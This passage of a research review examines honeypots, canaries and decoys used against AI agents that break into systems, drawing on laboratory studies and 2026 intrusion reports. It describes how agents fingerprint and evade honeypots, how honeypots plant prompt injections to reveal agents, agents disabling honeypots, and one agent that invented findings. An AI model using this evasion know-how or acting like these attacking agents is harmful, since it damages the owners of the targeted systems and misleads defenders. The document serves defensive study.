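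A fast response is a drawback when the alert is false. The legitimate agent that took the canary key shared the service with five attacking agents, all running on a model with 4 billion parameters. The service blocked four of the attackers and the legitimate agent, so one block in five was a mistake. In a trial on the 9.7-billion-parameter model, the legitimate agent left the bait alone, but it also failed to export its own records, as did every attacker, so avoiding the bait is weak evidence of good judgment. AgentSnare could also catch legitimate agents, because it places hints in the responses of a real application, where a customer's AI assistant might read and follow them.

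The 60-session trial also used the 4-billion-parameter model and allowed it only eight requests. A stronger model with more requests might have found another way in after the repair, or recognized the canary. Even for this model, zero thefts in 20 sessions is consistent with a true theft rate of up to 16%.

### Why the results differ

Whether an agent takes a decoy depends heavily on where it is placed. Ghifiardi's agent ignored bait beside the real leak, but another agent almost always took bait that replaced it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ATOBench*, found a similar pattern when they changed a practice web shop's responses instead of adding decoys. They ran five models in 225 matched pairs of runs, one with true responses and the other with some false ones. In one test, a proxy replaced every response to a common form of database attack with a failure message or an empty result.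 No model reported that flaw with proper evidence, despite a median of 14 extra actions. In another, the proxy removed a revealing detail from a login token only once, so the agents could recover it by logging in again. They correctly supported the finding in 44 of 75 runs.

The database test falsified the key response every time, so repeating the false response may have mattered as well as where it appeared. The false responses did not protect the server, where the attack still worked. An attacker who wanted to delete data would not have needed to see proof that the attack had worked.

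Decoys beside a real flaw can still help when an agent has more leads than it can check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, tested this in software's source code, where agents look for flaws to exploit later. In 300 recorded runs, agents spent 74% of their time verifying suspected flaws, and verifying one took 11 times as long as suspecting it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added code that looks like a known type of flaw but can never run. In one version the dangerous code runs only if some input x satisfies

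x² ≡ A (mod N).

This means that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. The defender multiplies two large secret primes to get N and picks A so that no such x exists. Anyone who knows the primes can confirm this quickly, but confirming it without them is a hard mathematical problem.

Across 33 open-source projects and five models, agents with a fixed budget found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws when the code contained decoys. An agent that knew there might be decoys still found 37% fewer than an equally informed agent searching the original code. The decoys left every real flaw in place, so an attacker with more money could keep looking. Honest researchers who search the published code for flaws to report would presumably lose time too.

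AgentTrap's agents had no such shortage, because they had an easy flaw to exploit. But Opus 4.6 also exploited most of its targets when they were undefended, and AgentSnare still stopped it. The decoys' content may explain the difference. AgentSnare gave agents what they were looking for, or something that looked like it, whereas AgentTrap asked them for a key, a request the better models treated as suspicious.

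AgentSnare and AgentTrap must keep the agent engaged with their decoys because it can return to the real target at any time. The router in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* instead cuts off an agent's access to the real application the first time it touches a decoy, even if it then recognizes the decoy and leaves. A customer who touches a decoy once by mistake also loses access.

The attackers' strength varied too. Both of ARTEX's zeros came from tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which also accounted for most of AgentTrap's effect. Opus 4.8 broke through the router's defense five times, and AgentTrap barely affected it. None of the four studies used the strongest models of late 2026, and Tracebit found that one of these, Astra, was the hardest to stop.

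The right comparison for a decoy depends on what the defender knows. A defender who has found a leak should close it, and can then leave a canary in its place to detect anyone who looks for it. AgentSnare and the router are meant for flaws that the defender has not found and so cannot repair. The useful test would compare them with a system that blocks a client on the same evidence, but neither study included such a system.

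## What happens when the attacker suspects a trap

In most of the laboratory trials, the agents had no particular reason to expect a trap, but real attackers will often expect one. Suspicion may help attackers avoid decoys, but it may also make them hesitate over real machines. Researchers measured both effects in people before testing for them in LLM agents.

### Doubt in human attackers

*The Tularosa study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) set out to separate the effect of decoys from the effect of expecting them. More than 130 professional red-teamers attacked a test network. Some faced decoys and others did not, and the researchers warned some participants in each group that deception might be present. Comparing warned and unwarned participants who faced no decoys shows the effect of the warning alone. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter,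 Major and colleagues, 2021) reports 138 participants and describes a full-day exercise.

The warning alone held participants back, plausibly because someone who doubts every machine will also leave real ones alone. An earlier pilot suggests this explanation, though it was small and had no control group. Attackers in it often mistook real machines for decoys, according to *The Next Wave*, a US National Security Agency review that the deception vendor Acalvio has republished. If the explanation is right, organizations that keep their traps secret, as most in the British government pilot preferred to do, give up part of the benefit.

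*Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) used a questionnaire instead of a network. It showed 47 people short excerpts of what an attacker might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants could mark the lines they would exploit, in order, and the lines they would avoid as traps, or mark nothing. Of the 174 excerpts, 80 were harmless, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained a trap.

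Kahlhofer and colleagues added traps to both harmless excerpts and excerpts with a real weakness. This let them check whether a trap draws attention away from a weakness next to it. On average, deception cut the chance that a participant would find the real weakness by about 22%. A questionnaire like this is much quicker to run than an exercise on a network. But participants lose nothing by marking a line, and doing so sets off no alarm, so they may be bolder in a questionnaire than during a break-in.

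### Models that name a trap and attack it anyway

Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave the same 174 excerpts to 21 language models for *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai. They compared the models' 10,962 answers, or three per model for each excerpt, with those of the 47 people.

| Measure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Fell for the trap | 78.5% | 37% |
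| Found the real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |
| Effect of a trap on attention to real weaknesses | Not significant | 22% reduction |

Every model fell for traps more often than the average person did, at rates from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were also better at finding real weaknesses, and the traps did not distract them. Horizon3.ai advises using decoys to detect agents but not relying on decoys to divert them.

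When a model mentioned a possible trap in its reasoning, it still attacked the trap 73% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Across the 21 models, there was essentially no correlation between how often a model noticed traps and how often it fell for them. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 98% of traps and fell for 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick noticed 10% and fell for 68%.

The 73% may overstate how often models attack the specific thing they suspect. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as decoys but then attacked another planted trap on a different line, which it took for a real target. In an example that fits the claim better, Claude Opus 4.7 saw an absurdly old version number, remarked that it might be a honeypot, and judged it worth probing anyway. That was a reasonable choice because probing carried no penalty here.

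The test also differed greatly from a real attack. According to the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, each model answered in a single turn from one fixed prompt, with no tools and no memory. But agents with tools sometimes behave the same way. In Tracebit's trial, GLM recognized that a decoy service was effectively endless and kept using it.

By contrast, when Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study with AI attackers, hrbrmstr reports that merely telling them about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. This agrees with the effect of Tracebit's fake security report, which labeled real targets as canaries. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and leave it for further research.

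The two tasks differ in a way that could explain this. The questionnaire asks models to mark traps, which warned all 21 that there might be some, so there was no unwarned group for comparison. An agent on a network also has to choose what to do next, and if it avoids everything suspicious, it may run out of targets. If this is right, a warning could make an agent less successful without making it much better at telling decoys from real systems, as happened with the people in the Tularosa study.

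### How attackers recognize honeypots

An attacker who suspects a trap is much better off if they can test that suspicion. Bridges and colleagues sort the methods of recognizing honeypots into four categories and consider how much an LLM that writes the honeypot's replies could help in each.

| Category | What gives the honeypot away | What an LLM can improve | What an LLM cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|
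| Contents and posture | Files or services do not fit what the machine claims to be | More varied and believable contents | Open ports and low-level network behavior |
| Outputs and behavior | Replies are wrong or arrive at the wrong speed | Replies that fit the situation | Realistic timing |
| Functional limits | Actions seem to succeed but have no real effect | Plausible messages of success | The missing effects, such as network traffic |
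| Combined features | Software weighs many weak clues together | Fewer fixed patterns to match | Clues from the other categories still add up |

The first method documented in actual use exploited a functional limit. Spammers in the early 2000s hid their addresses by sending mail through proxies, machines that pass on other people's traffic, and some of these proxies were honeypots. In 2004 Krawetz described a tool called Honeypot Hunter, which checked whether a suspected proxy had made the connection it reported. A honeypot that only pretended to pass on the traffic failed the test. Krawetz noted that defenders could detect the test in turn, and predicted that each side would keep adapting to the other.

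Zou and Cunningham saw that botnets could exploit the same limit more generally. Honeypot operators have a duty not to let their machines harm others, so a botnet can check whether a newly captured machine will take part in further attacks. Defenders can correct an unrealistic file or a wrong reply, but to pass this test they must either do harm or fake it convincingly.

Other methods of detecting honeypots depend on carelessness. Honeypot programs usually contain their own imitation of a protocol such as SSH, which differs slightly from the original. According to *Rouxii*, Vetterl and Clayton used such differences in a 2018 internet scan to identify 7,605 honeypots running nine different programs, needing only one packet for each. Owners had not updated 27% of these honeypots in the previous 31 months, so a honeypot would often still have the telltale difference after developers had removed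 it from the program. Later scans found more than 19,000 and 21,000 honeypots, and the first of these scans used just 20 signatures for default replies.

These numbers come from badly maintained honeypots and exclude any that the scans failed to recognize. Bridges and colleagues cite experiments showing that changing the default settings of Cowrie, an SSH honeypot, made it significantly harder to detect. But while a human attacker once had to read this research or obtain a tool based on it, an LLM agent's operator can paste the findings into a prompt.

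### Giving an agent the clues

In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis measured the effect of such a prompt. Their agent, also called Rouxii, goes through three steps before it attacks.

1. It scans a machine to see which services are running.
2. The model chooses from a set of ready-made probes, and ordinary code runs them. The same target therefore produces the same evidence every time.
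3. The model reads the results and labels each service as real, a honeypot or absent.

The agent ran in two versions that differed only in the prompt. One prompt contained only the probe results. The other also explained which results are known signs of a honeypot and gave a rule for classifying them. Each version ran on three open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion parameters.

The targets included the open-source honeypots Cowrie, Conpot (which imitates industrial controllers) and GasPot (which imitates fuel tank gauges). The researchers combined these with a real SSH server in eleven arrangements and repeated everything twelve times. They also tested two existing agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddyGPT, without clues. The trials produced 1,544 reports.

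| Agent | Honeypots identified | Real SSH server called a honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Rouxii without clues | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 7 of 142 (4.9%) |
| Rouxii with clues | 979 of 1,008 (97%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |
| PentestGPT | 106 of 1,008 (11%) | 19 of 101 (18.8%) |
| HackingBuddyGPT | 31 of 198 (16%) | 35 of 182 (19.2%) |

The telltale signs appeared about equally often in the results that the two versions of Rouxii collected. Without the clues, the models had the evidence but usually did not interpret it as deception. A defender whose honeypot goes unnoticed today may therefore be relying on a failure that an attacker can correct with a few paragraphs of text.

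The honeypots were well-known programs, and the prompt described the signs of those same programs. The jump from 19% to 97% therefore shows that a model can apply a list of clues, but not that it could work out the signs of an unfamiliar honeypot.

The industrial services, which made up 864 of the 1,008 honeypots, also had no real counterparts among the targets. The identification rate for them rose from 11% to 97%, but an agent that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100% without raising a false alarm. That rule would do badly on the internet, where a census cited in the paper estimates that only about one in five apparent industrial devices is a honeypot or otherwise anomalous. The SSH results are more informative because the targets included a real server. Rouxii identified 98 of 144 SSH honeypots (68%) without clues and 141 (98%) with them. This gain is smaller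 but still large, and Rouxii also raised fewer false alarms.

PentestGPT also scored low because it reached a proper verdict on only 382 of the 1,008 honeypots. The industrial honeypots accept a connection and then wait for a correctly phrased request. PentestGPT's general-purpose tools never sent one, so it kept probing a silent service. In the worst case a round took 149 minutes, compared with about five for Rouxii without clues. The honeypots had accidentally acted as tarpits, which can delay an agent even if it doesn't believe they are real. In 115 cases PentestGPT also made up findings about services it had failed to contact.

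Rouxii had to probe a service before labeling it. On an internal network, where nobody has a reason to contact a honeypot, that first probe would already have raised an alert. Recognizing the honeypot saves the agent time and keeps the rest of its methods secret, but comes too late to avoid detection. On the public internet, where honeypots receive scans all day, the defender learns very little from one more probe, so recognizing a honeypot is more useful to the attacker there.

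The researchers also tested whether suspicion changed the models' choices. After the agent had chosen its next action, they told it that honeypots were present and asked again. Most of the planned attacks remained in place after this warning, with Rouxii without clues switching from attacking to avoiding the target in 23% of cases and Rouxii with clues in 40%.

In some cases, the agent attacked a honeypot because it recognized it as one. The researchers had found flaws in the three honeypot programs and gave the agent ways to disable a honeypot or alter the information it presents. When given the clues, the agent chose to attack in 655 of 663 cases. Its instructions described the work as an authorized test, and the attack tools were ready-made, so the figure reflects its willingness to attack more than its skill. The researchers reported the flaws to the programs' maintainers, and Cowrie's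 maintainers have fixed the main one. But defenders who use honeypots to study attackers now have to consider that some of the records may be false.

### What recognition does to the odds

Suppose a network has one real target and n decoys, and an agent goes through them in random order. It recognizes each decoy with probability r and skips it, and it never skips the real target. The real target is equally likely to be in any of the n + 1 positions. If k decoys come before it, the agent gets past all of them with probability r^k. Averaging over the positions gives the probability that the agent reaches the real target without touching a decoy:

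(1 + r + r² + ... + rⁿ) / (n + 1).

With nine decoys and one real target, an agent that recognizes no decoys touches a decoy first 90% of the time. That chance is 88% at Rouxii's 19% recognition rate and 12% for the better-informed agent, which recognizes 97%. To raise it to 50% against the better-informed agent, the defender would need 53 decoys.

The formula assumes that the agent recognizes each decoy independently, but with nine copies of the same program, it would probably recognize either all of them or none. In that case, the chance of touching a decoy first is 90% of 1 − r, which is 73% at the lower rate and under 3% at the higher one. Using several different kinds of decoy therefore helps more against an agent with a list of clues than adding more of the same kind.

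The example also assumes that the agent can recognize a decoy without touching it. If the agent has to probe a decoy to recognize it, and the defender counts a probe as a touch, the chance stays at 90%. A canary key is hard to recognize without touching it, because the obvious way to find out whether it works is to use it.

### Spending a limited budget

Xie and colleagues studied an agent that must decide how much a target is worth when it might be a honeypot. They built a pool of 8 honeypots and 12 real machines with known vulnerabilities. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, had between $1 and $5 to spend on the model and tried to break into as many real machines as it could.

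Before connecting, a detector compares each host's replies with those of known honeypots and real systems. It rejects clear honeypots and gives every host a score b between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the host looks more genuine. The agent then attacks the host with the highest value of

bV − (1 − b)P − μc.

V is the severity of the host's vulnerability on a scale from 0 to 1, P is a penalty for entering a honeypot, and c is what the agent has already spent on this host. The factor μ rises when the agent spends its budget faster than planned. Xie and colleagues set P to 0.438. If a host has a severity of 0.9 and the agent has spent nothing on it, the host scores 0.77 when b is 0.9 and 0.23 when b is 0.5. After the agent breaks in, a second detector checks whether the machine behaves like a real one, and the agent leaves if it does not.

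The table shows the average number of real machines the agent confirmed over three runs at each budget. In this setup, it could break into at most four.

| Budget | Random choice | Equal budget per host | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

With three runs each, differences of less than one machine are weak evidence. Xie and colleagues saw larger effects when they removed parts of the policy at the $5 budget. Without the first detector, the agent still confirmed 3.33 machines, but the money it wasted on honeypots rose from $0.18 to $0.61. Without the second detector, it confirmed 2.66 machines. Without the factor μ, it confirmed only 0.33 because it kept spending on the same host.

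The most valuable part of the policy was thus being ready to abandon any host that had begun to take too many resources, which does not require recognizing a honeypot. Spam software got around tarpits in much the same way, by disconnecting early regardless of what caused the delay.

The detectors were less impressive than their scores. The first identified half of the honeypots and mistook no real machines for honeypots. By the formula above, an agent that skipped half of nine decoys would still touch a decoy first 80% of the time. The second detector correctly classified all 16 machines in Xie and colleagues' test, but it relied partly on checking whether a machine could send data out. They had configured the real machines to allow this and the honeypots to block it. This check exploits the duty that Zou and Cunningham identified, and it would fail on a real server whose firewall also blocks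 outgoing connections.

At $5, the full policy entered honeypots at the same rate as random choice (58%) but spent less on each one before leaving, which matters to an attacker paying for tokens. A defender waiting for alerts would have received about as many as before.

### Honeypots run by language models

Fixed replies can give a honeypot away, so one option is to have an LLM write new ones. The designs that Bridges and colleagues reviewed have converged on a similar structure. A filter checks each command first and answers simple or repeated ones with stored text, which keeps a flood of requests from overloading the model or running up the defender's bill. The LLM receives the rest, along with a record of the session so that its replies fit what came before.

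The early results were modest. In one three-week test on the internet, attackers who did more than scan entered an average of 5.83 commands on the best LLM honeypot and 2.96 on Cowrie. In another study, five graduate students judged only 52% of GPT-3.5's replies convincing. Newer models write better replies, but an LLM only describes the result of a command, so it cannot actually download a file or contact another machine. To support those actions, the defender has to connect the honeypot to a real system or network, which brings back the risks of high-interaction honeypots.

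Consistency is another weak point. *ReconPotBench* (2026) tests honeypots over several rounds of exploration on a Linux machine, since an attacker can compare earlier replies with later ones. LLM honeypots gave more realistic and useful replies than Cowrie, but they became less believable over the session, and details such as internet addresses often changed between rounds. AgentSnare's list of established facts addresses this problem.

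Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, ran the largest of these comparisons against LLM agents. They had five inexpensive models imitate 16 web applications and compared them with simple honeypots that follow fixed rules. The attackers were Claude Code, Gemini CLI and two simpler agents. The researchers gave each agent a specific goal, such as deleting a database table, and told it to give up if it could not succeed. They also told the agents that the target might be a honeypot, which they could report and leave.

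On average, the agents sent 78.5 requests to the LLM honeypots and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. They reported the LLM honeypots as fake in 24% of runs, but identified the rule-based ones most of the time. The agents' operators would have paid about 3.5 times as much as the defender, although an attacker using the cheap Gemini 3 Flash could spend less than some of the honeypots cost to run. Because the agents expected honeypots, these results are better evidence than a trial with unsuspecting attackers would be.

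Vero and colleagues also ran the agents against real versions of the applications, which shows how often the agents mistook these for honeypots. Gemini CLI detected the most honeypots, but it flagged real applications at a similarly high rate, so its reports were of little use. An attacker that abandoned the targets it flagged would often abandon real ones, which helps the defender.

The real applications provide another test of whether telling an agent to look out for honeypots harms its performance. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent exploited a vulnerable application, with and without that instruction.

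| Agent | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 58.8% |
| Simple agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Code | 92.5% | 98.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 91.2% | 88.8% |

The warning did not consistently harm the agents' performance, unlike in Tracebit's repetition of the Tularosa study. Each of these agents had one application and one goal, so it could not waste effort by moving between doubtful targets. A warning may slow agents down only when they have to choose where to go next, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

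LLM honeypots were easier to detect when instructed to do more than imitate the application. Vero and colleagues tried one instruction to attempt prompt injection if the visitor seemed to be an AI agent, and another to convince the attacker that the application was secure.

| Measure | Imitation only | Prompt injection | Claims of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per run | 78.5 | 49.1 | 101.9 |
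| Runs in which the agent detected the honeypot | 24% | 50% | 45% |
| Ordinary functions that worked correctly | 84% | 62% | 84% |

The injections often failed and alerted the agent instead. The honeypot also injected text into its replies to harmless test requests, which is why fewer functions worked. The claims of security kept agents busy for longer, but the agents also detected the honeypot more often. That may suit a defender who wants to occupy an attacker, but not one who wants to study the attacker undisturbed.

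When agents did detect a honeypot, they often cited contradictory replies or long delays. Even the fastest of the five models took more than three seconds to answer. DiffusionGemma answered in 0.6 seconds, and reusing stored replies cut the delay to 0.2 seconds. But the stored replies did not always fit the session, and Gemini CLI's detection rate rose from 50% to 79%.

Vero and colleagues' agents knew that honeypots existed, but unlike Rouxii they had no list of signs to check. The agents' explanations would be a start on such a list, and LLMs can help extend it. Bridges and colleagues describe Beekeeper, an LLM system that analyzes how realistic a honeypot is, and point out that an attacker could automate fingerprinting in the same way. LLM honeypots vary their wording, so a list of exact replies would soon be useless against them, but delays and missing effects are harder to vary. AgentSnare's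 trial against the Rouxii agent comes closest to testing an LLM-written decoy against an informed attacker, but it was too small to be conclusive.

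## What honeypots on the internet have recorded of AI attackers

Honeypots spread across the internet might show that AI attackers are becoming more common, and a canary inside an organization might reveal an agent soon after it breaks in. So far the evidence is better for canaries, but most of it comes from the laboratory of a company that sells them.

### Palisade's honeypot

In late 2024, Palisade Research put honeypots online to look for LLM agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a modified version of the SSH honeypot Cowrie that tests each visitor in two ways.

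1. The honeypot plants text in its login banner, in the output of common commands and in some of its files. The text asks the reader to run a made-up command. A scripted bot does not interpret the text, so a visitor that runs the command is probably an LLM agent or a person.
2. The honeypot measures how long the visitor takes to respond. In Palisade's own tests, agents running on GPT-4o usually replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read the text and type an answer.

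A visitor that runs the command in the planted text counts as a potential agent, and one that also responds quickly counts as confirmed. Speed alone is weak evidence of an agent, because most ordinary bots also respond in under 1.7 seconds. One visitor followed the planted text but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov suspect that this was a person who happened to comply, although a slow agent would look the same.

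The honeypots ran at ten addresses in several countries, under domain names that suggested sensitive systems. The table combines the paper's figures with later ones from the project's dashboard (Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*) and from a report on detecting AI attackers by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026).

| Date | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
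| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | At least 1 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The dashboard counts attempts rather than attackers. The 14 flagged attempts came from seven addresses, and three of those addresses produced ten of the attempts. None of those ten passed the timing test.

The counts show no rise. The honeypots flagged about 0.98 attempts per million interactions up to January 2025 and 0.71 per million during the rest of the year. They then flagged none in more than four million interactions. With so few attackers, the apparent fall could be due to chance.

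### One false flag in a million

If the honeypot wrongly flagged one ordinary interaction in a million, it would produce about 17 false flags over 16.6 million interactions. Palisade counted 14 potential agents, so all of them could be false flags even at this low error rate.

In general, if a share p of interactions come from agents, the detector flags an agent with probability s, and it wrongly flags anything else with probability f, then the share of flags that are correct is

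ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If one interaction in a million comes from an agent, and the detector catches half of those but also wrongly flags one in a million of the others, only a third of its flags are correct. Cutting the false-flag rate to one in ten million raises that share to 83%. When agents are this rare, the share of correct flags depends almost entirely on the false-flag rate, which is very hard to measure.

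Nobody has published the honeypot's false-flag rate. It may be far below one in a million for bots, since a script is unlikely to send a made-up command by accident. People are a more likely source of error, because a curious intruder or a researcher who knows about the project might run the command. The timing test should exclude most of these people, which makes the three confirmed agents better evidence than the other 11 flags. Another possible source of error is software that automatically sends back text it receives. Palisade could check for this by planting meaningless text in the same format and counting how often it comes back.

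The count could also be too low, because newer models are better at spotting planted text. *Say Shibboleth* reports a test of the same style of injection on five recent models. The injected text was an instruction to send the name of the agent's model to a particular address. In 30 runs the agents sent 27 messages there, but none contained the real name. Every agent recognized the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of the 21 runs analyzed for suspicion, the agent then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the injection. A recent agent might therefore still reveal that it is an agent, but it would also learn that it had probably reached a honeypot.

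### AI agents in the intrusions of 2026

On May 10, 2026, an attacker broke into a server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. The security company Sysdig attributed the later stages of the attack to an LLM agent, the first time it had recorded one. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker took keys to an Amazon cloud account from the server, used them to get a login key for another machine, and from there copied an internal database in under two minutes.

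Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timestamps span 69 minutes. The attacker first used the Amazon keys 62 minutes after starting to collect credentials, and finished about six minutes later. The 62-minute gap would have given a person time to review the results and start the next stage, so the timeline does not show that an agent ran the whole attack.

Clark's evidence that the attacker was an AI agent comes from its commands. They contained separators and limits on output length, which help a program that has to read the results into a limited context. The attacker reused passwords and names from earlier results. One block of commands began with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", while commands were arriving from six addresses faster than a person could type.

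Clark also argues that the agent guessed the name of a database table, since nothing on the machine identified the application. But the attacker had listed the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the name there, which weakens this evidence. Clark acknowledges that a well-written script could show any one of the formatting signs, so the case for an agent depends on finding so many of them together.

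The target of the May attack was probably a honeypot, although Clark never says whether it was. Sysdig had set up honeypots running vulnerable versions of marimo within hours of the flaw's disclosure in April. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) describes how these honeypots gave out fake cloud keys and a password for a decoy database. One intruder tried more than 15 ways of opening a remote connection and then used the fake password to log in to the database. The May attack followed a similar path, and Sysdig had a detailed record of the attacker's commands. However, Sysdig sells monitoring software, so it could also have recorded them on a customer's system. If the target was a decoy, the agent stole nothing of value.

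An attack on May 29 gives stronger evidence that the target was a decoy, because somebody must have prepared tests for the attacker before the attack. Clark (2026) reports in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* that a server error message contained a planted marker, and the attacker requested the address it pointed to. The attacker's software also repeated an invisible instruction hidden in the session text. Software that automatically follows every address it receives might also have requested the address, but repeating the hidden instruction makes an LLM agent more likely. Planted text therefore still worked on at least one real attacker in 2026.

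Sysdig reported a third agent-driven case in late June, a ransomware attack by an attacker it calls JadePuffer. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) reports that the agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration entries on a production server. When one login failed, it sent a corrected command 31 seconds later. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had still chosen the victim and set up the infrastructure (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). The agent also had a database password that it had not found on the victim's systems, so someone had probably stolen it earlier.

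Researchers found another campaign through the attacker's mistake. The attacker, who spoke Chinese, was using DeepSeek's model in a harness called Hermes Agent and giving it orders over Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the agent's logs, access keys and target lists. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, used these files to reconstruct the campaign.

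This attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets through automated and manual attacks. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent looked for vulnerable software, downloaded public attack code and abandoned one product when its few remaining targets seemed unpromising. None of the agent's attempts succeeded, because the targets required logins or lacked a setting that the attack needed. Working manually, the attacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 marimo servers.

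ARTEX has spread much more widely since its release in July 2026. According to Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), 2,557 systems had hosted it by early November, and 1,608 of these were live and publicly accessible. These systems can't be equated with individual attackers, because one attacker can run several and some may belong to legitimate security testers. Check Point learned how attackers used ARTEX from inside the attackers' control panels, so this evidence did not come from decoys either. ARTEX's developer withdrew the original code in October, but modified copies were already circulating.

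### Why internet honeypots gave little warning

ARTEX came out months after Palisade's counts from early 2026, so those counts cannot show whether the honeypots would have detected it. But AI-assisted attacks were already happening while the honeypots were running. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a September 2025 campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though not all of them were running autonomous agents. Yet Palisade's count of potential agents rose by only six between January 2025 and early 2026.

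The choice of service probably explains part of the difference. Palisade imitated an SSH server, while the agents in the Sysdig and Unit 42 cases attacked web applications, mostly through recently disclosed flaws. Sysdig's marimo honeypots received their first attack less than ten hours after the flaw became public. A honeypot is more likely to record new kinds of attackers if it runs software they have just started looking for, so its operator has to keep changing what it runs.

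Agents can also be more selective than bots. The agent in the Unit 42 case used a search engine for internet-connected machines and found 25,209 systems in China running n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It sampled about 100 of them and probed roughly 40. If it chose the sample at random, a honeypot posing as one of these systems had about a 0.4% chance of being included, and defenders would have needed around 175 honeypots for an even chance that at least one was. A worm that tries addresses at random would eventually reach most of those honeypots.

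Attackers who target specific victims may never visit a random server. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that an attacker can slow an agent's responses to make it look human, and that honeypots cannot detect AI that works entirely offline, for example to write malware. They recommend that organizations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents. This would cover many more services than a single research project can.

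### Attackers who run their agents on a decoy

The security company Zenity set up decoy AI servers, some imitating servers that run models and others imitating gateways that pass requests on to commercial models. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, including about 3,000 attempts to steal the keys that one popular gateway stores for AI providers. Attackers began trying to exploit a new flaw in the same gateway within five days of its disclosure.

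Some attackers used the decoy servers to run their own agents. One configured Strix, an open-source security-testing agent, to use a decoy and sent it against the website of a French online shop. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission, although repeated commands to retry suggest that a person was also steering it. Another group ran a system with five subagents through a decoy after using up its paid credits elsewhere.

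A decoy that poses as the model's host reveals much more about an agent than an SSH honeypot does, because it receives the agent's whole context, including the operator's instructions and the results of earlier steps. Defenders therefore don't have to infer from response times whether the visitor is an agent. Someone using OpenAI's Codex accidentally sent a session through one of Zenity's decoys and exposed a program for finding other vulnerable gateways, along with its results.

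Sysdig has seen the same practice on a real server. Morin reports that an attacker used a victim's unprotected Ollama model server to build an automated attack tool, and cites an estimate that 175,000 Ollama servers are publicly exposed. But these decoys attract only attackers who want free or anonymous computing power, not those who pay for a model or run one privately. Operators also have to decide how the decoy should reply, because a useful answer could help an attack on somebody else.

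### Catching an agent after it breaks in

To catch an intruder, a canary only has to be among the things an agent touches after entering a particular network; it need not attract agents from across the internet. Tracebit tested this with AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, in a replica of a company's Amazon cloud account. The agents started with limited access and ran on six models. In 59 runs, the account contained canaries and the nine traps from Tracebit's October trial.

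| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None reached |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

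The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs, and in most of them within five minutes. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. In an account without canaries or traps, the agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs.

ARTEX's wide searches help explain why it always hit a canary. In a screenshot that Tracebit published, ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 assets. If it had chosen them at random, it would have had a 71% chance of testing any particular canary and about a 98% chance of testing at least one of three. An agent with a specific target that tested only ten assets would have had about a 3% chance of testing a particular canary. Google's incident responders have seen similarly wide searches in real attacks, according to Tracebit. In one case, an agent listed more than 110,000 objects from a company's directory of users and machines.

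The laboratory setting limits the result. Tracebit sells canaries and decided where to put them, and its nine traps may have led agents toward canaries they would otherwise have missed. A real company has many more genuine assets, which could delay an agent's first contact with a canary. It also has legitimate users, who could cause false alarms. In Ghifiardi's trial, one legitimate agent took a canary key.

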